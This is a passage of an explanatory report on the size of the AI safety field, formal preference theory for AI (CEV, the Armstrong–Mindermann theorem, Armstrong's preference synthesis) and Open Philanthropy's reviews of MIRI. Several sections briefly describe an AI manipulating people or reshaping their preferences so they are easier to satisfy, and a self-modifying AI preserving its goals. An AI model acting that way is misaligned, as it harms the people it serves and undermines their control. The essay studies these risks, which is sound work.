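|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute spending | 2010 | $644,669 | Unpaid work | ProPublica |
| Singularity Institute full-time employees | February 2011 | 4 | Research fellows | Karnofsky |
| People in AI safety | 2022 | About 300 | Unclear, since the figure is second-hand | *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* |
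| Technical safety researchers | 2025 | About 600 | People outside self-described safety organisations | *Safety Research & Resources* |
| People working on major AI risks | 2025 | Several thousand | No precise boundary | *Safety Research & Resources* |
| Safety share of AI research | Reported 2024 | 2% | Unpublished work | Semafor |
| Safety share of conference papers | 2019 | 0.3% | Preprints, workshops and blog posts | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* |
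| Safety share of conference papers | 2026 | 8.3% | The same, and NeurIPS 2026 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* |
| Technical safety funding | January 2026 | $110–130 million a year | No breakdown by funder | Longterm Wiki |
| Google DeepMind spending | 2024 | £1.3 billion | Most computing | Arb Research |

### How many capabilities researchers there are for each safety researcher

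None of these sources counts capabilities researchers directly, so this comparison uses papers as a proxy for people. If the 999 safety papers were 8.3% of those accepted in 2026, the conferences accepted about 12,000 papers, of which about 11,000 were not about safety. A broad definition counts every safety paper, which gives a ratio of about 11 non-safety papers to 1 safety paper. A narrow definition counts only safety papers with a link to a known safety organisation or funder. If the papers that couldn't be checked resembled the rest, there were about 157 of these, and the ratio is about 70 to 1.

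These are also the ratios of researchers if people in both fields publish at the same rate. Some of the 11,000 papers are about fairness or reliability and do little for capabilities, which makes the ratios too high. But companies keep much of their capabilities research secret, which makes the ratios too low.

The secrecy also made one comparison of companies unreliable. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share of these publications was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers replied that Finke's program seemed to have missed many safety posts that Anthropic puts on a separate site, and that the leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. The true ratio of other research to safety research is therefore probably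 well above what their publications suggest. Arb Research's staffing figures are consistent with this. Safety teams of under 5% of staff mean more than 19 other employees for each safety employee, and teams of under 1% mean more than 99.

For safety as a whole, the gap is much smaller than the thousandfold gap in the earlier worked example. If returns follow a square root, an extra safety researcher adds only about three times as much as an extra machine learning researcher at a ratio of 11, and about eight times as much at a ratio of 70. Differences in personal fit could easily cancel either advantage.

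### Preference learning and preference theory

Much of the growth in safety has been in teaching models the preferences that people already state or show. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate higher. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* gives three examples of "value learning": RLHF, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. All three start from judgements, behaviour or principles that people already have, and none requires a theory of what people would want after thinking longer.

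Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, found more than 1,500 papers with alignment-related keywords on the preprint server arXiv in 2024. A keyword search misses relevant papers that use other words and can pick up papers that mention alignment only in passing.

They describe alignment as a process that changes a model's parameters, θ, in light of the distance

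‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖,

where ω is the target and the functions f and g put the model and the target on a common scale. Alignment is *empirical* if ω is observed human behaviour, and *prescriptive* if ω comes from axioms chosen in advance. Most recent work is empirical, they report, and they consider this a mistake, because people are fairly good at stating rational principles and rather bad at following them.

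A theory of reflective preferences would belong on the prescriptive side, but Rodemann and colleagues also put much other work there, including constitutional AI and the rule-based rewards that trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Rewarding a model for getting a sum right doesn't show what anyone would want on reflection. The prescriptive share of alignment research is therefore a very loose upper limit on the size of preference theory.

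The website for Arb Research's catalogue, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), links 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify. That is far too generous as a count of preference theory, since one of them is about generating artificial training data. Five agendas come closer:

- **The learning-theoretic agenda**, which Vanessa Kosoy works on, seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems and defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. Arb Research counts 3 full-time researchers.
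- **Agent foundations** studies what agents and goals are. Arb Research names eight people but gives no full-time figure. One recent essay in this group asks whether alignment is just a matter of becoming more coherent, which bears directly on reflection. Most of the others are about different things.
- **Tiling agents** is the study of how a system can modify itself and keep its goals. It has 1 to 10 researchers, including Abram Demski, who also works on agent foundations.
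- **Aligning to context** has about 5 researchers, some of them at the Meaning Alignment Institute. They doubt that anyone can usefully separate human values from the practices in which people express them.
- **Aligning to the social contract** has 5 to 10 researchers, who want AI systems to follow civic principles of the kind that citizens with different values could accept.

The last two groups are looking for alternatives to a formal theory of preferences as much as they are trying to build one. The count ranges from 3 people, for the learning-theoretic agenda alone, to about 35, for all five groups at the top of their ranges, with some people counted twice. A reasonable guess is around 10.

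That guess leaves out economists and philosophers who study reflection without AI in mind, and anyone who works on it privately. It also relies on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, whose compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. One reader found that an entry on an unrelated agenda listed papers under seemingly invented titles. Arb Research's staffing estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

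But such errors are too small to close the gap. Even if preference theory had 35 researchers, the 500 or more people in iterative alignment would outnumber them by at least 14 to 1. The gap with machine learning looks wider still. Of the 55,794 conference papers, about 53,500 were not about safety and 27 were on agent foundations, a ratio of roughly 2,000 to 1. The real ratio may be lower because much of the theory appears only in blog posts, or higher because many of the 27 papers probably have little to do with preferences.

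So the commenter's premise is still nearly true of preference theory, but someone who leaves machine learning for a popular part of safety can no longer rely on it. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, had 657 papers at the same conferences, 24 times as many as agent foundations.

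## What formal work on preferences has established

A small field is a good choice for a newcomer only if its researchers can get results. Since 2004, the few people working on preference theory for AI have produced a description of what they are looking for, several theorems about what won't work, and one detailed but unfinished method.

### What people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea of volition with an example. Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. Someone who knows that it is in box B doesn't help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

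Fred's volition is easy to work out because he lacks only one fact. Yudkowsky extended the idea to everyone alive and to much larger changes. Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they hope to be, and had matured together. A powerful AI would act on those wishes where they agree.

Yudkowsky named three problems that can arise in extrapolating a person's wishes. *Spread* is unpredictability in the result. The woman who wanted a dog is an example, because her answer depends on what she learns first. *Muddle* is contradiction among the person's wishes, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

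All three should weaken the case for acting on a wish, especially when the wish is to make something happen rather than to prevent it. Agreement also depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not just on how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

But Yudkowsky didn't say how to calculate any of this. In his account, an AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. He called the complicated part "the dynamic" and didn't specify how it works. He described spread, muddle and distance as ad hoc, and gave no formula for how much support a given amount of muddle cancels. So nobody can use the definition to check whether the 10% outweigh the 60%.

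He also thought this problem was easier than designing a goal system that doesn't wipe out humanity by accident. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI with complicated targets. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the 2004 version obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. CEV is the best-known target in preference theory, and it is useful only after other people have solved harder problems, which weakens the case that preference theory is the most urgent kind of safety research.

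Philosophers had already proposed something similar for individuals. In an *ideal-preference theory*, what is good for a person depends on what she would want under better conditions, such as full information. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended this family of theories for advanced AI in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They gave the example of Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want to. They hoped that extrapolating preferences to such conditions would remove these conflicts, simplify people's values, and bring them closer to one another's. For example, two people who worship different gods might agree more if both learned that neither god exists.

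Muehlhauser and Helm doubted that we can learn what people want by asking them. In one experiment they cite, researchers showed each man two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed him the one he hadn't chosen. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

Neuroscience seemed more promising to them. Some studies suggested that the brain has several systems for valuing things, including one that repeats whatever worked before and another that plans towards goals. If the planning system is more consistent than Mary's behaviour, researchers might be able to extract her preferences from it directly. That would be real progress, but her habits are also part of her, so someone would still have to decide that the planning system's valuations are the ones that count.

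Muehlhauser and Helm listed as open questions which extrapolation procedure an AI should use, whose values it should extrapolate, and whether those values would converge. They also listed whether a computer could carry out the calculation, whether it could do so without causing harm, and how much small errors would matter. A theory that answered these questions would be nearly complete, so in 2012 the recommendation was mostly a research programme.

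### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine a person's *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. This limits inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function from what people do and might otherwise let a machine avoid the philosophy.

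"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as two components, a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what she wants. The planner turns R into behaviour, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is a policy π, which lists what she does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. An observer sees π and tries to recover p and R.

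Suppose that Mary is on a diet, a colleague offers her cake, and she eats it. At least three explanations fit.

| What Mary wants | How she plans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Rationally: she picks what she wants most | Eats the cake |
| Health | With a weak will: she gives in to whatever is in front of her | Eats the cake |
| To avoid cake | Perfectly anti-rationally: she always picks what she wants least | Eats the cake |

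Watching Mary for longer wouldn't help the observer, because Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. If Mary also joins a gym and throws away the biscuits at home, most people would conclude that she has a weak will. But a rational woman who enjoys cake, gyms and throwing away biscuits would do exactly the same, and so would an anti-rational woman who hates all three.

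The proof takes one line. For any reward function, such as a passion for collecting stamps, we can define a planner that ignores it and always produces Mary's actual behaviour, π. This planner and reward function are together compatible with π, so everything Mary will ever do is consistent with her caring only about stamps.

This matters if a machine has to act for her. Say it must stock her kitchen with either cake or fruit, and the right choice is worth +1 to her and the wrong one −1. If the machine guesses wrong, its *regret*, the shortfall from the best it could have done, is 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann applied an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for every policy, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the worst possible. So no policy can guarantee less regret than the coin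 toss does here.

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this preference doesn't favor the sensible explanation of Mary's behavior, even though an anti-rational Mary sounds contrived. They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

1. Start with a sensible pair (p, R) that takes N bits to describe. A short program can apply p to R and so produce Mary's policy π.
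2. A few more lines turn π into a degenerate explanation. For example, they can define a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Mary does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward.
3. The degenerate explanation therefore takes at most N + c bits, where c is the small cost of the extra lines. The same holds whichever pair one starts from, so the degenerate explanation is always close to the simplest one possible.
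4. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged, because the two reversals cancel. This also costs only a few bits, so Mary's real wants and their exact opposites are about equally simple.

The result assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Explanations that are "about equally simple" can also still differ somewhat in program length. When people turn program length into probability, they usually halve the probability for each extra bit, so an explanation that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the sensible explanation is the shorter one.

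Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case preferring simpler explanations would favor the wrong ones. Their evidence is that a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers can shift what people will pay, and the account would have to give the size of the shift and explain why it seems larger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is false, the sensible and degenerate explanations are about equally complex, and simplicity still doesn't identify the right one.

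Mary's behavior fits both a cake-lover who does what she wants and a cake-hater who always does the opposite of what she wants. The difference may not matter while Mary acts for herself. It matters once a machine takes the reward function from one of these descriptions and pursues it competently, because the machine would fill her kitchen with cake under the first description and keep cake out of it under the second.

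The remedy is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational. People must share some of these, since they often agree about each other's motives. If we assume that Mary usually chooses things she wants, we can rule out the cake-hater. It is harder to know whether the assumptions are right, and whether they are enough to distinguish the cake-lover from the weak-willed dieter.

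Armstrong says in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that a machine learning people's biases and wants together would also need further assumptions. The theorem therefore partly supports the LessWrong commenter. More data and better learning programs can't replace a theory of preferences, because someone has to supply the assumptions.

Later work examines the limits of particular assumptions. Psychologists often describe weak will as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose Mary divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until she gets it. Cake is worth 4, and refusing it brings a health benefit worth 10 five days later. At lunch, the cake is worth 4 to her and the health benefit only 10/6, or about 1.7, so she eats the cake. Ten days earlier, the cake was worth about 0.36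 to her and the health benefit about 0.63, so she planned to refuse.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, showed that the behaviour of agents who discount future rewards non-exponentially generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward functions to identify the best policy for them.

Results for people who are still learning are more mixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) models an observer who watches someone improve with practice. In one version, the learner's average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks towards zero. In another, the learner's behaviour settles into a slightly noisy version of the best strategy. The paper proves that some methods of inferring preferences have guarantees in these settings, and that in other cases no guarantee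 is possible.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour can be free of error. It adds that a program meant only to imitate people doesn't need their true preferences, as long as the ones it infers help it to imitate them. Imitation is therefore easier, but a perfect imitation of Mary would also copy behaviour that goes against her preferences, such as eating the cake.

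### Combining partial preferences

Armstrong next proposed looking at people's thoughts as well as their behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and humans supply the assumptions and the method. The plan is meant to produce a *utility function*, which gives each possible state of the world a number for how much the person prefers it.

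The raw material is what Armstrong calls *partial preferences*. These occur in a person's own mental models and compare situations that differ in only one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. He decided to count them as the person's preferences, which is a normative assumption. It gets round the theorem because thoughts carry information that behaviour doesn't. The method then has roughly six steps:

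1. Collect Mary's partial preferences at about one moment, along with their strengths. She is actively thinking about very few of them, so include what she would think if someone asked her a short hypothetical question.
2. Work out what her thoughts refer to, by finding which features of the world vary along with them.
3. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations she has never considered.
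4. Put their strengths on a common scale.
5. Raise or lower their weights according to her *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her own preferences.
6. Add everything up.

Suppose Mary's liking for cake has a strength of 3 and her concern for her health has a strength of 2. She also wishes she didn't want cake. If this meta-preference halves the weight of her liking, cake scores 1.5 and health outweighs it. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, cake scores 2.25 and outweighs health. Both seem fair ways to interpret her wish, and nothing Mary has thought so far determines which one to use.

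Armstrong knew the method left many choices like this one open. He hoped they wouldn't matter much, because any sensible version would include people's strong preferences against disaster. That may be enough to stop an AI from killing everyone, but it doesn't settle what Mary would want on reflection.

The method depends on several other assumptions. An AI must be able to find partial preferences in a brain and identify what they are about. Short questions must reveal preferences without creating them. The strengths of very different wants must fit on one scale, and adding those strengths must make sense.

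The third step is perhaps the hardest. One reader said he valued happy experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to a simple invented agent with contradictory preferences and suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine them. Armstrong gave the overall approach a little over a 10% chance of working, but was 95% confident that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

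The method corrects preferences that depend on false beliefs, but it isn't meant to improve people. A cruel person would get a cruel utility function unless he already had a strong wish to be kinder. CEV would also have required working out what he would want after he had matured, and Armstrong made the problem more definite partly by requiring less of this reflection.

### Whether an AI keeps its goal

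Related work is about systems that rewrite their own code. An AI with the goal of curing malaria has a reason to keep that goal, because a version with a different goal would probably cure less malaria. But it also has to be sure that a new version will pursue the goal, and a result in logic makes that difficult.

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. It can't check all of the successor's proofs in advance, since then it wouldn't need the successor. So it needs the general principle that if T proves an action is safe, then the action is safe.

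The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why T can't supply this principle. According to Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S" for some statement S, then T also proves S. An AI whose axioms gave it the general principle could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. Giving the successor weaker axioms avoids this problem, but its own successor then needs even weaker ones. Researchers who study tiling agents look for designs that avoid this decline.

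The argument is the same whether the AI's goal is to cure malaria or make paperclips. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein's technical agenda for MIRI, therefore treats reasoning about successors as part of building reliable agents and covers the specification of values in a separate section. In 2004, Yudkowsky had called keeping a goal fixed relatively straightforward in theory and thought choosing a good goal was harder.

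The two problems can conflict. A self-modifying AI is supposed to keep its goal, but the woman who wanted a dog was right to change her mind, and an AI that preserved her original preference would prevent the kind of change that preference theory is meant to describe. Armstrong's plan includes a compromise. He wanted it to produce a utility function, partly because utility functions seem to survive self-modification better than messier kinds of preference.

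### The case against preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right thing to study. They reject four views: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences; that rational agents maximise expected utility; that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences; and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. They offer a broad review and a research agenda, and don't claim to have a decisive argument against any of the four.

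They challenge, among other things, the standard model of human error. Many learning systems assume *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of c), and β measures how rational the person is. If cake is worth one unit more to Mary than fruit and β is 2, she picks cake about 7.4 times as often as fruit. People in this model make random mistakes but choose the better option more often than the worse one. So if Mary gives in to cake at every lunch, a system that uses this model will infer that she prefers cake.

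Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people can't always weigh one of their values against another. A man may be unable to rank a career abroad against caring for his father at home. A slightly higher salary wouldn't settle the choice, as it would if the two options were tied. A single utility function can't represent his situation, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

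*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes what happens when researchers force a person with incomplete preferences to choose. He may have one utility function for his career, ν₁, and another for his family, ν₂, and combine them on the spot as wν₁ + (1 − w)ν₂. The researchers record his choice but not the weight w, so a model trained on the record represents an improvised compromise as a settled preference.

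A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Ana ranks three answers A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward function would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if they contain no such cycles.

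There is also a moral objection. Dale and Saad (2024) note in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that sadists have preferences too. They accept that preferences are easier to work with than most moral concepts, because social scientists know how to measure them and machine learning researchers know how to extract them. But a field can be tractable because its members have replaced the question they care about with an easier one, so tractability doesn't make preferences the right target.

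Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather AI systems followed standards that suit their roles and are negotiated by the people the systems affect. On this view, an AI that prepares tax returns should meet the agreed standards for tax advisers, even if a client would prefer it to hide some income.

### When AI systems change what people want

The theories so far mostly assume that a person's preferences exist before the AI arrives. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) rejects this assumption. It distinguishes immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values, and reviews evidence that all four change. People often come to like an option more after choosing it. They also judge a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor gives the chance of survival instead of the equivalent chance of death.

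So an AI that asks people what they want may affect the answer, and one that recommends videos every day for years may affect it much more. A July version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, an AI can succeed by changing those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Muehlhauser and Helm had given an extreme example, in which a powerful machine rewires people to want only to lie on the ground.

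Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as a control problem that unfolds over time. An AI's actions change both the world and the person, and a good system would keep the changes in her preferences within limits. For example, she should endorse the changes on reflection, and they shouldn't result from manipulation.

Armstrong and Mindermann had sketched a definition of manipulation, in which an AI pushes a person into situations where she acts very badly by her own reward function. But they take that reward function as given. A definition that covers Kanwal and Tran's cases must also specify when a change in the reward function itself is legitimate.

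This is also a problem for CEV. If reflection partly creates preferences, an AI can't simply look up what Mary would want after long thought. The result depends on which books she reads, whom she talks to and in what order, and the AI would choose all of these.

### How preference theorists can reply

A preference theorist can accept most of these criticisms and treat them as reasons to do more preference theory. For example, preferences can be incomplete, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves list partial rankings and utilities with several components as alternatives to a single number, and these are also formal theories of preference. The man with a sick father is a counterexample only to theories that require a complete ranking of options.

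Human values may also be less complicated than some have claimed. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that many of our values follow from a smaller number of basic ones. For example, someone who wants a flu vaccination usually wants it because she wants to avoid flu, and an AI that knows this can predict what she thinks about a new vaccine without asking her. The argument is plausible for means and ends, but it assumes that people are fairly sensible about means, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said we need. It also doesn't help much with the dieter, who wants two conflicting things for their own sake.

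Reflection matters more when preferences change. Kanwal and Tran want people to endorse the changes on reflection, and someone has to specify what that requires. Reflection also matters for negotiated standards. If the people negotiating are badly informed or have adapted to unfair treatment, we may want to know what they would agree to after hearing more. I think this is the theorists' best reply, although it shows only that the problem is hard to avoid, not whether anyone can solve it.

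Developers would still need some theory to make a sufficiently intelligent AI aim at the right thing, although some people expect such an AI to work out human preferences by itself. The theorem shows that "whatever explains our behaviour" isn't a precise enough target. The theory might not need to be complete, because an AI that understands how people ordinarily interpret one another could pick up many of the shared assumptions, and it might ask Mary about the cake when it is unsure.

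Reflection may not always help either. Dale and Saad discuss the argument that we have no good reason to trust our values, because natural selection shaped them without regard to moral truth. If an idealised Mary finds this convincing, she may abandon values that the real Mary would die for. The theory then needs a criterion for whether she has learned something or gone wrong, and more information alone won't provide one.

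### What has reached working systems

The widely used parts of preference theory are mostly the older ones, which take preferences as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles satisfy certain conditions, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that they always prefer the gamble with the higher average. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this theorem as part of the justification for training models on a numerical reward. The book adds that real preferences drift and depend on context, so they don't fully meet the conditions.

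Work on reflection has produced much less that engineers can use. After two decades, there is still no procedure for working out what a real person would want on reflection. But very few people have looked for one, so slow progress isn't strong evidence that the problem is hopeless. Two researchers, Armstrong and Mindermann, ruled out a tempting shortcut for a much larger field with a basic result that has a one-line proof. A capable newcomer could reasonably hope to prove something similar about which assumptions are enough, but has less reason to expect a finished theory within ten years.

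| Result or proposal | Use in built systems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical utility for preferences | In use | RLHF trains models on a numerical reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes |
| Boltzmann rationality | In use | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and alignment |
| Impossibility of a reward model for cyclic preferences | A known limit of systems in use | The proof covers any reward model, including those in RLHF |
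| Armstrong–Mindermann theorem | A warning to designers, with no component to install | It shows that assumptions are necessary but doesn't supply them |
| Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences | Worked example only | *Full toy model for preference learning* applies it to an invented agent |
| CEV and ideal-preference theories | Not ready to build | Yudkowsky left the dynamic open, and Muehlhauser and Helm listed the choice of procedure as an open question |
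| Löb's theorem applied to self-modifying AI | No direct use in current language models | These models don't choose their actions by proving them safe |
| Control of how AI changes preferences | Proposed framework | Kanwal and Tran published it in 2026, and their conditions still need a test for reflective endorsement |

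## What funders and researchers have judged this work to be worth

So few people have worked on preference theory that their results can't show what a newcomer would add. Funders of neglected theory have still had to guess. The best-documented case is MIRI, which until 2012 mostly tried to build a community of people who cared about AI safety, and in 2013 turned to theoretical research that almost nobody else was doing.

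### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that already saw AI as a serious danger, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. The money would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, so the decision depended largely on what a few more theorists would add.

MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, tried to describe how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. Much of it was about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. For example, a particular 300-digit number is either prime or not, but someone who hasn't done the calculation can reasonably think it probably isn't prime. A theory of logical uncertainty would give rules for such guesses. It would be related to preference theory but not part of it, because it concerns how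 an agent reasons and leaves open what the agent should want.

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether another new hire was likely to contribute much.

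Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth result, so it presented the result to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make advanced AI safer.

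The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, but one thought few computer scientists could have written the paper on a system that checks mathematical proofs. Open Philanthropy compared the five results, taken together, to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more, which supports the earlier worry that people in small fields lack colleagues to correct them.

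The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind current language models, led to transformative AI (AI with a very large effect on the world) within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant up to then. The grant was partly for the theory, but it also rewarded MIRI for drawing attention to the problem of giving AI the right values, which MIRI had discussed in depth as early as 2001, and for the time its staff had put into the review. Another reason was neglect, since few people worked on these risks and ordinary funders were unlikely to support MIRI. Open Philanthropy also saw great potential value in supporting the research if its own low opinion of it turned out to be wrong.

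MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer conversations, whether or not the research had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' verdict is weak evidence about the research, and outsiders can't easily tell good work of this kind from bad. That would be a serious drawback for anyone who might enter the field.

The other reason is that few people knew the subject well and had no ties to MIRI. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI, but he had also worked with its researchers. The other advisers were less involved, and they shared Open Philanthropy's intuition that safety research is most useful when it stays close to the latest machine learning. Anyone with that intuition will probably rate a programme of pure theory lower.

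A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before, largely because of one review. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)*, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had very favourably reviewed MIRI's work on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

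Given most of its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, but it had become more confident that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists another grant to MIRI of $2,652,500 over two years.

### Dewey's probabilities

In 2017, Dewey published his own assessment of what MIRI called *highly reliable agent design*, which covered logical uncertainty, decision theory and the problem of trusting a successor. He thought there was about a 25% chance that such theory would apply to the first advanced AI systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a working AI system. He also thought the theory might need too much computing power to be usable.

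Few AI researchers had become advocates of the work, which lowered his estimate further. He gave the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build safe systems if it matured and people did little other alignment research.

But Dewey was about 75% confident that some of the other alignment research under way was more promising, particularly Christiano's idea of training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that succeeded, there would be little need for the theory. This lowered his estimate to about 10%, which he treated as the relevant figure for funding.

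Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that small mistakes early in a design can be very hard to correct later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes as a result. Soares thought a better theory of reasoning would help developers avoid similar mistakes in AI. He didn't think a system had to be proven safe before anyone ran it, so Goertzel's 2010 objections to proof don't apply to his case for theory.

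Another reader suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had examined and criticised it. Comparisons of small fields generally carry this risk.

Dewey gave an example where a lack of supporters was misleading. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although it had convinced few professional philosophers, which he attributed to social barriers and poor communication. He doubted that this also explained the lack of support among AI researchers, because the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and some had praised individual results.

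An extra researcher can still add more in a neglected field even if its research has only a 10% chance of being useful. In the earlier example of a field with a thousandth as many researchers as machine learning, dividing by ten for this uncertainty leaves the small field ahead by a factor of 100 with logarithmic returns and about 3 with square-root returns. But Dewey's 10% assumes that the research has already reached a high level of maturity. Anyone deciding whether to enter the field also has to multiply by the chance that it gets that far, which Dewey didn't estimate.

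Dewey wanted someone to keep doing this research, partly because few others would and partly to find out whether it was better than it looked. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that and was ambivalent about funding more theorists. Although the field was tiny, he valued having it more than he valued adding another researcher to it.

His doubts apply less to preference theory than to the rest of MIRI's work. He noted that AI researchers had taken much more interest in other topics MIRI had proposed, including how to specify values for an AI. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, had made aligning AI with human values central to his research. Open Philanthropy's advisers had also consistently found these other topics more promising than agent design.

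### MIRI turns away from theory

MIRI's own opinion of theory later fell, for a different reason. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) describes its repeated changes of approach. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. The Agent Foundations period began in 2013. From 2017 to 2020, most of the effort went into new research directions that needed much more engineering.

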